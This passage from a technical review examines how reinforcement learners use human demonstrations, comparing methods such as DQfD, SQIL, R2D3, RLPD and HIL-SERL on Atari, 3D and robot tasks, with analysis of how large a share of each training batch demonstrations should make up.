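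### What happened when researchers removed a loss

Hester and colleagues trained DQfD without some of its losses on two Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. Without the margin loss, DQfD started with much lower scores and improved more slowly, as we would expect from the argument about ungrounded values. Removing the ten-step value loss lowered early scores nearly as much.

"Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations" also compares DQfD with three earlier ways of using demonstrations. All four methods learned from the same recordings of a human player. All four also used prioritised replay and multi-step value targets, which made the earlier methods stronger than their original versions. ADET (Accelerated DQN with Expert Trajectories) originally learned from recordings made by a trained network, so this comparison also tests it on human data.

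| Method | How it uses the recordings | Imitation loss | Result in the two games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQfD | Keeps them permanently, with a priority bonus | Margin | Best |
| ADET | Essentially as in DQfD | Cross-entropy, the usual behaviour-cloning loss | Below DQfD, well above the other two |
| Replay Buffer Spiking | Fills the buffer with them at the start | None | Well below DQfD and ADET |
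| Human Experience Replay | Mixes them into every batch | None | Well below DQfD and ADET |

Human Experience Replay kept drawing human transitions throughout training, yet it did much worse than the two methods with an imitation loss. Drawing demonstrations more often evidently wasn't a substitute for imitating them. But the methods also differ in other ways, including whether they train on demonstrations before playing, and Hester and colleagues chose two games in which DQfD had set records.

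R2D3's success without an imitation loss doesn't contradict these results. It had billions of steps in which to try the actions missing from the recordings, and it did not have to play well at the start. Gulcehre and colleagues report that a learner they label DQfD failed on all of their tasks. They made that learner by removing the memory from R2D3's network and changing nothing else, so the comparison tests the effect of memory and provides little evidence about the margin loss.

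### Imitating through the reward

A value loss can also produce direct imitation if the designer replaces the task's rewards. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) gives every demonstrated step a reward of 1 and each of the learner's own steps a reward of 0. Half of each batch comes from the demonstrations and half from the learner. The learner never sees the real score and can collect reward only by doing what the demonstrator did.

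Unlike behaviour cloning, SQIL also teaches the policy how to get back to familiar situations. In the recording, the player who jumped through the corridor landed on squares 2, 4, 6 and 8, so a clone on square 1 has no example to follow. With SQIL's rewards, and an ordinary maximum in the targets for simplicity, square 8 is worth 1, square 6 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, square 4 is worth 2.71 and square 2 is worth 3.44. Walking from square 1 to square 2 earns no immediate reward but is worth 0.9 × 3.44 = 3.1. Jumping to square 3 is worth 2.2, because the policy then needs another unrewarded step to rejoin the route. The policy therefore walks to square 2 and then jumps as the player did.

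The average reward for imitation depends on the share of demonstrations in each batch. When the policy copies the demonstrator perfectly, its own copy of the step is stored with a reward of 0, while the demonstrator's has a reward of 1. If demonstrations make up half the batch, the average is 1/2. Under uniform sampling, it would equal the demonstrations' share of the stored data, perhaps 5%, and would keep shrinking as the learner added its own steps. Reddy and colleagues found that this decay did no harm if they stopped training once the loss had levelled off.

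The link to behaviour cloning is more than a resemblance. Write x for Q(s, a) − γV(s′), where V is the value of a situation. A step with reward 0 has a loss of x², and the same step with reward 1 has a loss of

(x − 1)² = x² − 2x + 1

Changing the label from 0 to 1 therefore adds a term, −2x, that lowers the loss as the network raises the value of the demonstrated action. Reddy and colleagues show that when γ = 1, the sum of these terms over a whole recording equals the behaviour-cloning loss, apart from the value of the starting situation. The remaining x² terms keep the values consistent from one step to the next, so SQIL is close to behaviour cloning with an added penalty that carries information about how the game works.

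The experiments used recordings from trained programs, not people. In a car-racing game with 20 recordings, a clone scored 698 when the car started in the usual direction, while SQIL and the program that made the recordings both scored 704. When the car started sideways, a position absent from the recordings, the clone drove off into the grass and scored −45, while SQIL steered back to the road and scored 375.

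In a lunar-landing game with a similar change of starting position, SQIL succeeded 89% of the time and a clone 7%. SQIL's success rate fell to 12% when it couldn't use its own experience, and to 41% when it ignored what each action led to. These results show that a policy trained this way can imitate a program's demonstrations over a long stretch of play, but not how well it would copy a person, whose play is less regular.

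### Pulling toward a cloned human policy

Another approach is to train a behaviour-cloned model of people, τ, and penalise the policy π for differing from it. The demonstrations then go into τ, and a coefficient λ takes over the role of the demonstration share. The usual measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖τ) = Σ_a π(a) · log(π(a) / τ(a))

which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. In a given situation, the policy maximises

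Σ_a π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives Q(a) = λ · log(π*(a)/τ(a)) + λ · log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

λ · log Z − λ · KL(π‖π*)

The policy affects only the last term, and that term is best when it is zero. The optimum is therefore π = π*, or

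π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

The policy starts from the probability that people choose an action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's value. Suppose one action is worth 0.5 and another is worth 1, and people choose the worse one 80% of the time. The policy chooses the worse one 71% of the time at a weight of λ = 1, 60% at λ = 0.5, and 3% at λ = 0.1. The two actions are equally likely at λ ≈ 0.36. These numbers depend on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten.

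This rule takes into account how much the actions differ in value, whereas the margin loss treats a slightly worse human action and a disastrous one the same way. If the human action were worth 0 instead of 0.5, the policy would choose it 60% of the time at λ = 1, down from 71%. But if τ gives an action a probability of exactly zero, the policy never chooses it, however high its value.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used this objective to choose moves during play. Their algorithm repeatedly simulates a turn, keeps a running average of how much each move earns, and approaches the formula above with more repetitions. They tested it on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at once, with a cloned policy trained on human games. At λ = 0.1, it predicted people's moves about as well as the clone did and scored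 1.4 times as much against copies of the clone. At λ = 0.001, it beat the same kind of search without the penalty by about 5% in score and about 6% in predicting moves. A weak pull toward human play therefore didn't make the algorithm play worse in this game, where doing well depends partly on what the other players expect.

Some methods use the reverse penalty, KL(τ‖π). The optimal policy is then π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (c − Q(a)), where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here is how often this policy chooses the worse action in the same example.

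| λ | With KL(π‖τ) | With KL(τ‖π) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very large | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 71% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 15% |

The reversed penalty grows without limit as the probability the policy gives to an action people take approaches zero, so the policy keeps at least a small probability on every such action. Jacob and colleagues did not find the choice of the penalty's direction critical in their games.

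For a fixed τ, minimising the reversed penalty amounts to behaviour cloning with τ's outputs in place of recorded human actions. τ can provide these in any situation, while a recording covers only the situations its player reached. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) applies the reversed penalty to simulated driving, in the situations that the policy itself reaches. The quality of that guidance depends on how well τ predicts human behaviour in situations that were never recorded.

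## How much do demonstrations improve scores and success rates?

Demonstrations can help a policy learn sooner or end up better, but researchers can't tell which if a study stops early. In the corridor with ten pits, random pressing reaches the coin about once in 43,000 attempts. After 10,000 attempts, a learner without a recording has a 79% chance of never having scored, so a learner with one recording may appear to have solved an impossible task. After 200,000 attempts that chance falls to 1%, and the recording appears only to have saved time. With twenty pits the average wait grows to about 1.9 billion attempts, so for most purposes the learner without a recording never catches up.

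The measured improvement also depends on the baseline. Comparing a learner that uses demonstrations with an otherwise identical one trained without them measures how much the demonstrations add. Several robot studies instead compare the learner with behaviour cloning, which measures how much learning from reward adds to the demonstrations. Others compare it with another method that uses the same demonstrations, which gives little information about the value of human data.

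### Forty-two Atari games

Hester and colleagues ran DQfD on 42 randomly chosen Atari games. One person played each game three to twelve times, which produced roughly 6 to 84 minutes of play per game at 15 actions a second. The baseline had the same network design, prioritised replay and multi-step value targets, but no demonstrations, no training before play and no imitation loss, so the comparison measures the combined effect of those three additions.

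DQfD scored higher than the baseline over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games. The baseline took 83 million steps on average to catch up, more than a thousand times the number of transitions in the largest set of recordings. Cloning alone didn't explain the lead. DQfD started out ahead of a clone trained on the same recordings in 31 games, and the clone scored below the demonstrator's best score in all 42.

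Hester and colleagues also compare final performance, using each learner's average score over its best stretch of three million steps. The baseline is ahead in 22 games and DQfD in 20. The two scores are within 5% of each other in 11 games, and among the rest DQfD leads by 17 games to 14. Some of the differences are very large, in both directions.

| Game | Person's worst and best game | DQfD | No demonstrations | Clone |
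| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 32,300 to 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 | 576 |
| Private Eye | 70,375 to 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |
| Hero | 35,155 to 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 |
| Seaquest | 56,510 to 101,120 | 12,362 | 1,863 | 196 |
| Road Runner | 8,400 to 20,200 | 50,200 | 51,688 | 8,795 |
| Gopher | 2,500 to 22,520 | 7,810 | 12,003 | 1,143 |
| Video Pinball | 8,409 to 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 | 10,656 |

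In Montezuma's Revenge, Hosu and Rebedea had scored 218 points with five and a half hours of human play in a second buffer. DQfD scored over 4,600 with about 20 minutes of human play, while its baseline essentially never found the key. DQfD still reached only about a seventh of the person's worst score. In Private Eye, the clone scored slightly higher than DQfD, so copying the person accounts for the whole gain there. Hero is the clearest case in which demonstrations led to a policy that beat both the person and the baseline.

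In Road Runner, DQfD outscored the baseline for the first 36 million steps, after which their scores were level, so the demonstrations sped up learning but didn't raise the final score. In Video Pinball, the baseline scored five times as much as DQfD and three times as much as the human demonstrator's best game. An imitation loss that keeps a policy close to a weaker player's would produce this result, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

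Two of the paper's best-known figures also depend on what we compare them with. Hester and colleagues count 14 games in which DQfD beat the best human recording. The baseline did the same in 11 of those 14, partly because the human player wasn't very good at those games. DQfD also beat the best published result for a deep reinforcement learner in 11 games, but in four of them (Alien, Asteroids, Battle Zone and Gravitar) the researchers' own baseline scored higher than DQfD.

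### Tasks where the baseline never scores

Gulcehre and colleagues designed eight simulated 3D tasks in which a learner would almost never find the reward by chance. Each task ends with a large apple, which is the only positive reward in seven of the eight. Reaching the apple can take hundreds of actions. Colours, shapes and positions change with every attempt, so replaying a recorded sequence of button presses doesn't work. The 100 human recordings of each task averaged between 280 and 853 frames, depending on the task.

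R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks and did better than the average demonstrator on four. R2D2, the same learner without demonstrations, never earned a positive reward on any of the eight, although every learner trained for at least 10 billion steps. A behaviour clone with the same memory also failed on all eight, though it occasionally earned a reward on two, too rarely to show up in the plots. Neither demonstrations nor reward alone was enough to learn these tasks.

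Even with demonstrations, learning could take tens of billions of steps, and R2D3 never solved the remaining two tasks, Remember Sensor and Throw Across, which demand the most memory. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that starting each replayed sequence with a blank memory gave the network too little context. If so, exploration was no longer the obstacle, and more demonstrations would not have fixed the problem.

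### Robot arms in simulation

Vecerik and colleagues compared demonstrations with a hand-tuned reward, another form of human help. Their simulated robot arm had to insert a peg, a computer drive, a flexible clip or a cable into a socket. The simplest reward was given only once the plug was fully in. The hand-tuned one rose as the plug approached the opening and then moved down the hole. Designing it took care, because a reward based only on distance to the goal had left the learner stuck on the outside of the socket.

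With the hand-tuned reward, the learner solved all four tasks without demonstrations. Adding the 100 human demonstrations made it learn better and more reliably across 64 runs of each method. With demonstrations, it did nearly as well using the simple reward as it did using the hand-tuned one. In effect, guiding an arm by hand for 10 to 15 minutes replaced the work of engineering a reward. The trained policies usually took a quarter to half as many steps as the person had.

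The learner needed only one recording to learn the clip task from the simple reward, and the benefit of adding more tapered off at 50 to 100. Vecerik and colleagues found this surprising, since a recording contains only one rewarded transition. The result fits the way value spreads backwards from a single reward in the corridor. They also repeated the clip task on a physical arm. There, the learner with demonstrations and the simple reward learned faster than the baseline with the hand-tuned reward, though they show only two runs.

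*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* trained a simulated arm using 100 demonstrations per task, recorded in virtual reality. The baseline used hindsight experience replay, which stores a failed attempt a second time as if the object's final position had been the goal. With demonstrations, the learner needed a quarter as many steps as the baseline to learn to push a block to a target, and half as many to learn to slide a puck. Only 7 of the 100 sliding demonstrations had succeeded, but relabelling the goal made the other 93 useful too.

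On a third task, lifting a block to a point in the air, the baseline always failed. Random movements almost never close the gripper around a block, and relabelling can't teach a robot to lift a block it never picks up. To stack blocks, the robot has to overcome this difficulty several times.

| Height of tower | With demonstrations | Clone | No demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 blocks | 99% | 65% | 0% |
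| 3 blocks | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 blocks | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 blocks | 50% | not reported | not reported |
| 6 blocks | 32% | not reported | not reported |

In the first two rows, the learner was rewarded only for finishing the tower, while in the others it was rewarded for each block in place. The results for five and six blocks also rely on starting some practice attempts from the middle of a recording, which is easy in simulation but usually impossible on a real robot. There were only two runs for five blocks and one for six. Each figure is a run's best success rate during training, or the median of these where there were several runs, so it may overstate how well a learner did if its performance went up and down.

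The results depended on how the demonstrations were used. Cloning them and then training the clone with reward did no better than cloning alone, with success rates of 65% for two blocks and 1% for three. The cloned policy started with some skill, but the network that estimates values was still untrained, and its bad estimates ruined the policy almost immediately. Keeping the demonstrations in the buffer but removing the imitation loss made learning about half as fast for three blocks and led to no successes on taller towers.

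RLPD, which has no imitation loss, can work with little human data. Ball and colleagues tested it on 21 simulated tasks and reported up to 2.5 times the performance of the best earlier method. The earlier methods also had the stored data, most of which came from other policies, so the gain reflects the method more than the demonstrations.

Ball and colleagues' more relevant test uses only human data and covers three tasks for a simulated hand: spinning a pen, opening a door and moving a ball. They kept the 22 human trajectories and discarded the rest of the dataset. RLPD still beat the best earlier result on these tasks, which they score by how quickly the hand finishes.

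That success depended on layer normalisation, a step inside the network that rescales the intermediate values ψ for each input to a fixed overall size. If we set that size to 1, and w is the network's last layer of weights, then

|Q(s, a)| = |wᵀ relu(ψ(s, a))| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖ψ(s, a)‖ ≤ ‖w‖

where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. The bound holds for every action, including those that nobody tried. The false value for walking into the corridor's pit could still be wrong, but it couldn't grow without limit as it spread back through the targets. When Ball and colleagues removed this step, RLPD made no progress on any of the three tasks with the 22 trajectories. A study that had tested only that version might have concluded that 22 demonstrations are too few.

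### Real robots

On physical robots, the strongest results come from combining demonstrations with corrections that a person makes during training. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system built on RLPD. Training typically starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations. A person then watches the robot practise and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or into trouble. These corrections are added to both the demonstration buffer and the buffer of the robot's own experience. The reward comes from a classifier trained on camera images of successes and failures that operators produced by steering the robot.

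HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of 12 tasks, which included plugging memory into a computer motherboard, using two arms to fit a belt over two pulleys, and using a whip to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower. A run of 100 successes is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours of robot time for most tasks and 6 hours for the belt.

Luo, Xu and colleagues also trained policies by imitation alone. On ten of the tasks, these policies had the same number of demonstrations and practice episodes as HIL-SERL, and a similar amount of correction. Corrections were impractical for Jenga and for flipping an object in a pan, so those policies were trained to copy 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively. The imitation policies succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, from 2% on the belt task to 95% on clipping a cable in place. They took 9.6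 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL's final performance was much better, but this comparison measures what reward adds to human data, not how much the demonstrations help.

The value of the human data itself shows up in a smaller experiment on three tasks.

| Task | No human data | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | HIL-SERL | Imitation alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
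| Inserting memory | 0% | 48% | 100% | 29% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 0% | 0% | 100% | 41% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% | 46% |

Without any human data, the robot learned none of the three tasks. Adding demonstrations let it learn to flip the object. They didn't help with the dashboard task, even though the robot had about ten times as many as usual, and it succeeded only with corrections. A demonstration shows the situations a skilled person gets into, while a correction starts from a situation the robot's own policy has reached, so more demonstrations can still leave out what the robot needs. More demonstrations also didn't help the cloned policy flip the object. It succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200.

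Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, reached similar success rates in less time, on different tasks. A person gave 20 successful demonstrations for each of five real-arm tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap, meshing gears and plugging in a connector, and then corrected the robot as it practised. The policy first reached 90% success without help after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, and finished at 91.7% to 100%.

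ReF-HIL learns more from each human intervention than HIL-SERL. It learns separate value estimates from successful human experience and uses them as a lower bound on the policy's own estimates, so that it doesn't undervalue human-like actions. It also lowers the value of up to ten of the robot's actions just before the person steps in. In the researchers' own comparison, ReF-HIL learned more efficiently overall and reached higher final success rates than HIL-SERL. Both systems had human demonstrations and corrections, so the comparison shows how much the way human data is used matters, but not how well either system would do without it.

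### When the learner manages without help

Demonstrations help less when a learner can find reward for itself. Ball and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking task that gives reward at every step, using a large store of data from a mediocre policy. When they loaded all of it into the learner's buffer at the start, the learner improved faster at first but ended at a lower level than one trained without it, probably because the old data crowded out the learner's own experience. When they instead drew half of each batch from the stored data, the learner still improved faster and matched, but did not exceed, the final level of the one trained without that data.

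*Rainbow-DemoRL* (Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov, 2026) compared many ways of using demonstrations when a simulated arm picks up, pushes or stacks cubes. The reward again arrives throughout the task. One group of methods put stored data straight into training. Another pretrained a policy or value estimates on the data and then continued with practice. A third kept a policy trained on the data as a source of suggested actions. Filling half of each batch with stored transitions, as in RLPD, gave the largest improvement of any single approach, and none of the pretraining methods learned as fast. One method in the third group blended the suggested actions with the policy's own according to how uncertain its value estimates were, and it gave no improvement over the baseline.

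Bhatt and colleagues took these demonstrations from a trained policy, not from people. They collected 5,000 to 10,000 trajectories per task after the policy had trained for over a million steps, and kept only those with at least 90% of its best score. Human recordings would be far fewer and less consistent, so the ranking might change. The time saved also doesn't account for the time spent training that first policy.

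Their measure doesn't separate learning speed from final success rate either. It compares the area under each learner's curve of success rate against practice steps with the baseline's area. Suppose the baseline jumps from 0% to 50% success after 200,000 of a million steps, for an area of 0.4. A learner that jumps to 100% at the same point has an area of 0.8, an improvement of 100%. If the baseline instead jumps to 100% after 600,000 steps, its area is still 0.4, so the learner's improvement is still 100%, even though both reach the same final success rate. Bhatt and colleagues also left out the one combination of task and robot that the baseline failed to learn within a million steps, where demonstrations might have mattered most.

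Adding demonstrations sometimes makes the result worse. Sun, Van and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated arm to reach a target around a small obstacle, then swapped in a larger one. The original policy hit the larger obstacle, and the learner had 150,000 more steps to adapt. Without demonstrations, all six trained copies eventually succeeded in every test, so demonstrations could not raise the final success rate. Near-perfect demonstrations from a trained policy did not consistently speed up adaptation either.

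A person then recorded ten successful demonstrations in virtual reality. Two methods that added an imitation loss to the policy's update ended with average success rates of 33% and 50%. The spread between copies shows that two of the six succeeded every time with the first method and three with the second, while the rest never succeeded. A third method trained a separate policy to imitate the person and used it only to influence the value estimates. All six of its copies succeeded every time, and they reached a stable success rate of 90% in about 20% to 25% fewer steps than the learner without demonstrations. Individual runs varied by about as much as that difference, so the gain in speed is uncertain.

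Even if the reduction in training steps is real, recording the demonstrations may have taken the person more time than it saved the computer. Recording ten acceptable demonstrations took 35 minutes because 220 of the 230 attempts failed to qualify. The full 150,000 steps took about two hours of computing, so the reduction would save roughly 20 minutes.

Sun and colleagues also tried three harder scenes, with demonstrations from a scripted route. With an extra pillar in the way, the learner without demonstrations never succeeded in testing, while the method with the separate clone averaged 83% success and one with an imitation loss averaged 50%. With a tall box, the imitation-loss method reached 100%, while the separate-clone method and the learner without demonstrations each reached 17%. When the researchers moved the target instead, the separate-clone method and the learner without demonstrations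 each reached 67%, and the imitation-loss method reached 33%. Small changes to a task can therefore change which method works better and whether demonstrations help at all.

### Would a learner without demonstrations catch up?

The studies that included a learner without demonstrations suggest different answers for different tasks.

| Comparison | Source of demonstrations | Faster learning | Higher final level |
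| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQfD, 42 Atari games | One person | Yes, in almost every game | In 20 games; lower in 22 |
| R2D3, eight 3D tasks | Three people | Baseline never learned | On six tasks |
| Insertion with a hand-tuned reward | A person guiding an arm | Yes, and more reliable | Both solved all four tasks |
| Pushing and sliding | People in virtual reality | Four times and twice as fast | Both learned the tasks |
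| Lifting, and stacking two to four blocks | People in virtual reality | Baseline never learned | Yes |
| HIL-SERL, three real tasks | People, including corrections | Baseline never learned | Yes |
| Reaching around a larger obstacle | One person | Perhaps 20% to 25%, with one method | No; lower with an imitation loss |

When the baseline earns some reward early on, it usually closes most of the gap. In Hero, however, the baseline was still far behind after 200 million steps, and smaller gaps remained in a few other Atari games. Longer training might have closed some of these gaps, but we can't tell which from the early lead alone.

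When the baseline gets no reward, more of the same training may not help. In the Baseball task, R2D2's copies touched the bat less often as training went on, so their behaviour was moving away from the reward. Nothing in this trend suggests that such a learner would find the apple with ten times as many steps, although it would have more chances to do so.

Better exploration can sometimes substitute for demonstrations. Hester and colleagues list an earlier result from a learner that received a bonus for reaching screens it had rarely seen. It scored 3,706 points on Montezuma's Revenge without any human play, about four-fifths of DQfD's score, while DQfD's own baseline scored almost nothing. A plain baseline's score of zero therefore doesn't show that a task needs human data. DQfD still beat this kind of learner on four of six Atari games with rare rewards. In the 3D tasks, Gulcehre and colleagues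 tried two other learners designed to explore better, and neither solved any task it attempted.

People can also provide the missing information in other ways. "Hindsight Experience Replay" solved the lifting task without demonstrations by starting half of the practice attempts with the block already in the gripper, which made it the easiest of the paper's three tasks. Vecerik and colleagues' hand-tuned reward provided similar help with insertion. Both methods need someone who understands the task well enough to choose a useful starting position or write down a measure of progress, while a demonstration only needs someone who can do the task.

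Demonstrations can make training practical on a physical robot even when a learner without them would eventually catch up. The simulated lifting task took about a million steps with demonstrations, which *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* equates to six hours on a real arm. A learner that needed four times as many steps would take a day, and one that needed a thousand times as many would take about eight months, during which someone would have to keep resetting the blocks.

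## What share of each training batch should be demonstrations?

R2D3 learned best when about one training sequence in 256 came from a human demonstration. RLPD takes half of every batch from previously collected data. These shares differ by a factor of about 128, although both teams of researchers tried several values before recommending one.

### Very small shares in the 3D tasks

To measure the effect of ρ, Gulcehre and colleagues trained 120 copies of R2D3, five for each combination of four shares and six tasks. They left out the two tasks that R2D3 had failed to learn. A copy counted as successful if it collected the large apple in at least 75% of its last 25 attempts.

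Lower shares of demonstrations consistently did better than higher ones across the six tasks together. A share of 1/256 was best on Baseball, Navigate Cubes, Push Blocks and Wall Sensor Stack, while all four shares worked about equally well on Drawbridge and Wall Sensor.

The pooled result is more reliable than the result for any single task because it rests on 30 copies per share instead of five. If a share works 60% of the time, five copies will include two or fewer successes in about a third of experiments. Luck clearly mattered on Wall Sensor Stack, where one copy in the main experiment learned quickly and the other four stayed flat. But even the pooled plot's error bars cover only the middle half of the plausible values. The measure also doesn't account for speed, so a share that took twice as long to reach the same result would look just as good.

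### Around one half

Ball and colleagues tested RLPD with previously collected data making up 25%, 50% and 100% of each batch. Performance was not very sensitive to the choice between 25% and 50%. The 25% share slightly improved the final level on a simulated walking task, but made learning slower and less consistent between runs on tasks with rare rewards. At 100%, the learner never trained on its own experience and did badly. Most of the previously collected data came from programs. The smallest share tested was also 64 times R2D3's best one, so the finding doesn't extend to shares that small.

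They also compared half-and-half sampling with loading the earlier data into the learner's buffer. Loading a large set of mediocre walking data this way had hurt learning. With only the 22 human trajectories for the simulated hand, the results differed by task. In pen spinning, half-and-half sampling helped the learner find rewards because more of each batch contained rewards. In door opening, the learner with the preloaded buffer explored just as well, but its results varied more between runs.

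Drawing a fixed half of each batch from demonstrations leaves room for the learner's own experience when there is a large store of old data, and keeps human recordings well represented when there are only a few.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, continued training a policy that had already learned from a program's data and found similar problems at both extremes. When they used only new experience, the policy's average score dropped from about 4,500 to below 3,000. Drawing uniformly from old and new data together kept the score stable at first but led to a lower final score.

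On a real robot, half-and-half sampling improved safety more clearly than it improved success. In *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Image-Based Grasping with Scarce Demonstrations*, Chan, Leung and Bergstra (2024) trained a policy for an arm with a suction gripper on 50 human demonstrations of lifting a bag of rice out of a bin. The policy then practised for 200 attempts. It succeeded in 36.5% of attempts with half-and-half sampling and 31.5% without it. The arm's protective stop was triggered in 6.5% of attempts with half-and-half sampling and 17.5% without it.

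These figures include the early attempts, when the policy was still poor. The difference in success is ten attempts out of 200, which could easily be due to chance. The difference in stops, 13 against 35, is less likely to be, although repeating the training might give a different gap.

Uniform sampling would still have given the human demonstrations a substantial share of each batch in this experiment. Each attempt lasted six seconds at ten actions a second. If the demonstrations were equally long, they made up all the data at the start, 50% after 50 attempts and 20% after 200. This estimate ignores the robot's own successes, which the system also added to the demonstration buffer. The experiment therefore compares a fixed 50% share with one that starts higher and ends lower.

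*Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) made a similar comparison while retraining a goalkeeper on a scenario it had failed. Half-and-half sampling again gave better performance and faster training than random draws from a shared buffer. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) also uses half-and-half sampling when its learners start without pretraining.

### When an even mixture did worst

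Klein and Cosgun got the opposite result with human data in *Mixing Human Demonstrations with Self-Exploration in Experience Replay for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their task was to steer a character around nine obstacles to a goal, with a reward at every step based on the remaining distance. They collected 100,000 transitions from a person at a keyboard and 100,000 more from a learner exploring by itself, then trained on data that was 0%, 50% or 100% human.

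Learners trained on either source alone eventually succeeded slightly more than 60% of the time, in a test where some layouts had no route to the goal. The learner trained only on human data reached that rate sooner and found shorter paths. The learner trained on an even mixture was the most erratic and had the lowest success rate and the longest paths.

The recorded demonstrations differed from the learner's experience in the actions available as well as in skill. Each action had five components, which the keyboard could set only to 0 or 1, while the learner could choose any value from 0 to 1. Klein and Cosgun suggest that this mismatch may explain the poor result. The reward was also frequent enough for a learner to succeed without demonstrations, so we can learn little from the experiment about tasks where a learner needs demonstrations to find any reward.

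### Sweeps from 2026

In *Learning Loco-Manipulation From SMPC Demonstrations With Sparse Offline-to-Online RL*, Schuck, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) varied the share of demonstrations in each training batch for a four-legged robot with an arm. A planning program produced the demonstrations in simulation by trying many possible movements and keeping the best. The share made almost no difference on three tasks: reaching a location, pushing a box and setting a tire upright. On the hardest task, rolling a tire, training failed when the share was below 50% and progressed more steadily when it was above 50%.

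In all of these runs, the learner stopped using the program's data once its own success rate reached 10%, so the share applied only early in training. It still had a lasting effect on tire rolling. Schuck and colleagues suggest that training on more demonstrations early gave the learner better value estimates around successful situations, which helped it later.

In *RISE*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied the share of stored data in each training batch for a two-armed robot that sorts bricks from a moving conveyor belt. The stored data combined expert demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts. The rest of each batch was new data from a model that predicts what the cameras would see after each action. The robot succeeded completely in 5% of tests when the stored share was 0.1, 25% at 0.3, 50% at 0.6 and 30% at 0.9.

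RISE attributes the failure at 0.1 to the policy losing skills it had already learned, and the decline at 0.9 to the policy being tied too closely to old data. The robot picked up and placed bricks successfully 90% of the time at both 0.6 and 0.9, so the decline came from later parts of the task. RISE also trains its policy to reproduce recorded actions, labelled by how good they were, so its stored data influences the policy more directly than R2D3's demonstrations do.

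*Never Too Late for Force* (2026) compared three shares of earlier human-guided data in training for a towel-folding task: none, a third and half. Using none was much worse than using either a third or half, and half gave faster improvement than a third. But the new data came only from moments when a person had intervened, so both sources were human-guided, and the results provide little evidence about how to balance a person's actions against the robot's own.

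| Study | Source of the earlier data | Shares compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gulcehre and colleagues | Three people | Four, including 1/256 | 1/256 best on four tasks, little difference on two |
| Ball and colleagues | Mostly programs | 25%, 50%, 100% | 50% the best compromise |
| Klein and Cosgun | A person at a keyboard | 0%, 50%, 100% | 50% worst |
| Schuck and colleagues | A planning program | Several, above and below 50% | Little difference on three tasks, at least 50% needed on one |
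| Yang and colleagues | People and the robot | 10%, 30%, 60%, 90% | 60% best |
| *Never Too Late for Force* | Earlier training data | 0%, 33%, 50% | 50% fastest, 0% much worse |

### Letting the share change by itself

DQfD does not fix the share of demonstrations in each batch. How often it sampled them relative to uniform sampling kept rising during training on the hardest Atari games, but levelled off on most others.

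Even if demonstrations are always sampled at the same multiple of the uniform rate, their share of each batch can fall as the buffer grows. Suppose DQfD samples its 50,000 human transitions at three times the uniform rate. They make up 30% of each batch when the buffer holds 500,000 transitions in total, but only 15% when it holds a million. The share stays constant only once the buffer is full.

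The rise on the hardest games doesn't show that a larger share of demonstrations raised the score, because Hester and colleagues give no results for DQfD with a fixed share.

*Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* also lets the mixture vary, according to how closely stored behaviour matches the current policy. In one maze task, scoring whole trajectories this way gave better final results than scoring each transition separately, even though its batches contained less new data.

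### Was 1/256 oversampling at all?

A share of 1/256 sounds negligible, but R2D3's own experience vastly outnumbered its demonstrations. The 100 Baseball recordings averaged 492 frames and give about 1,130 sequences, or 11 each, while the buffer for R2D3's own experience had a capacity of 500,000. When it was full, R2D3 drew each human sequence about

(1/255) × (500,000 / 1,130) ≈ 1.7

times as often as one of its own. The same estimate ranges from 1.2 on Push Blocks to 3.3 on Wall Sensor, the task with the shortest recordings.

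These figures assume that the capacity counts sequences. Gulcehre and colleagues don't give the unit, but this is the more natural reading because their buffers store sequences and their batch size of 32 counts sequences. If the capacity counts single steps, the buffer holds only about 12,500 overlapping sequences, and R2D3 drew human sequences about one twenty-third as often as its own. The length of the recordings is a smaller uncertainty. The environment repeats every action for two frames, so 492 frames may be only 246 of the learner's steps, which would roughly double the first estimate.

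On the more natural reading, R2D3 slightly oversampled human demonstrations for nearly all of training. It would have sampled each demonstration sequence as often as each of its own once it had stored about 288,000 sequences, or 11.5 million steps, and it trained for at least 10 billion steps.

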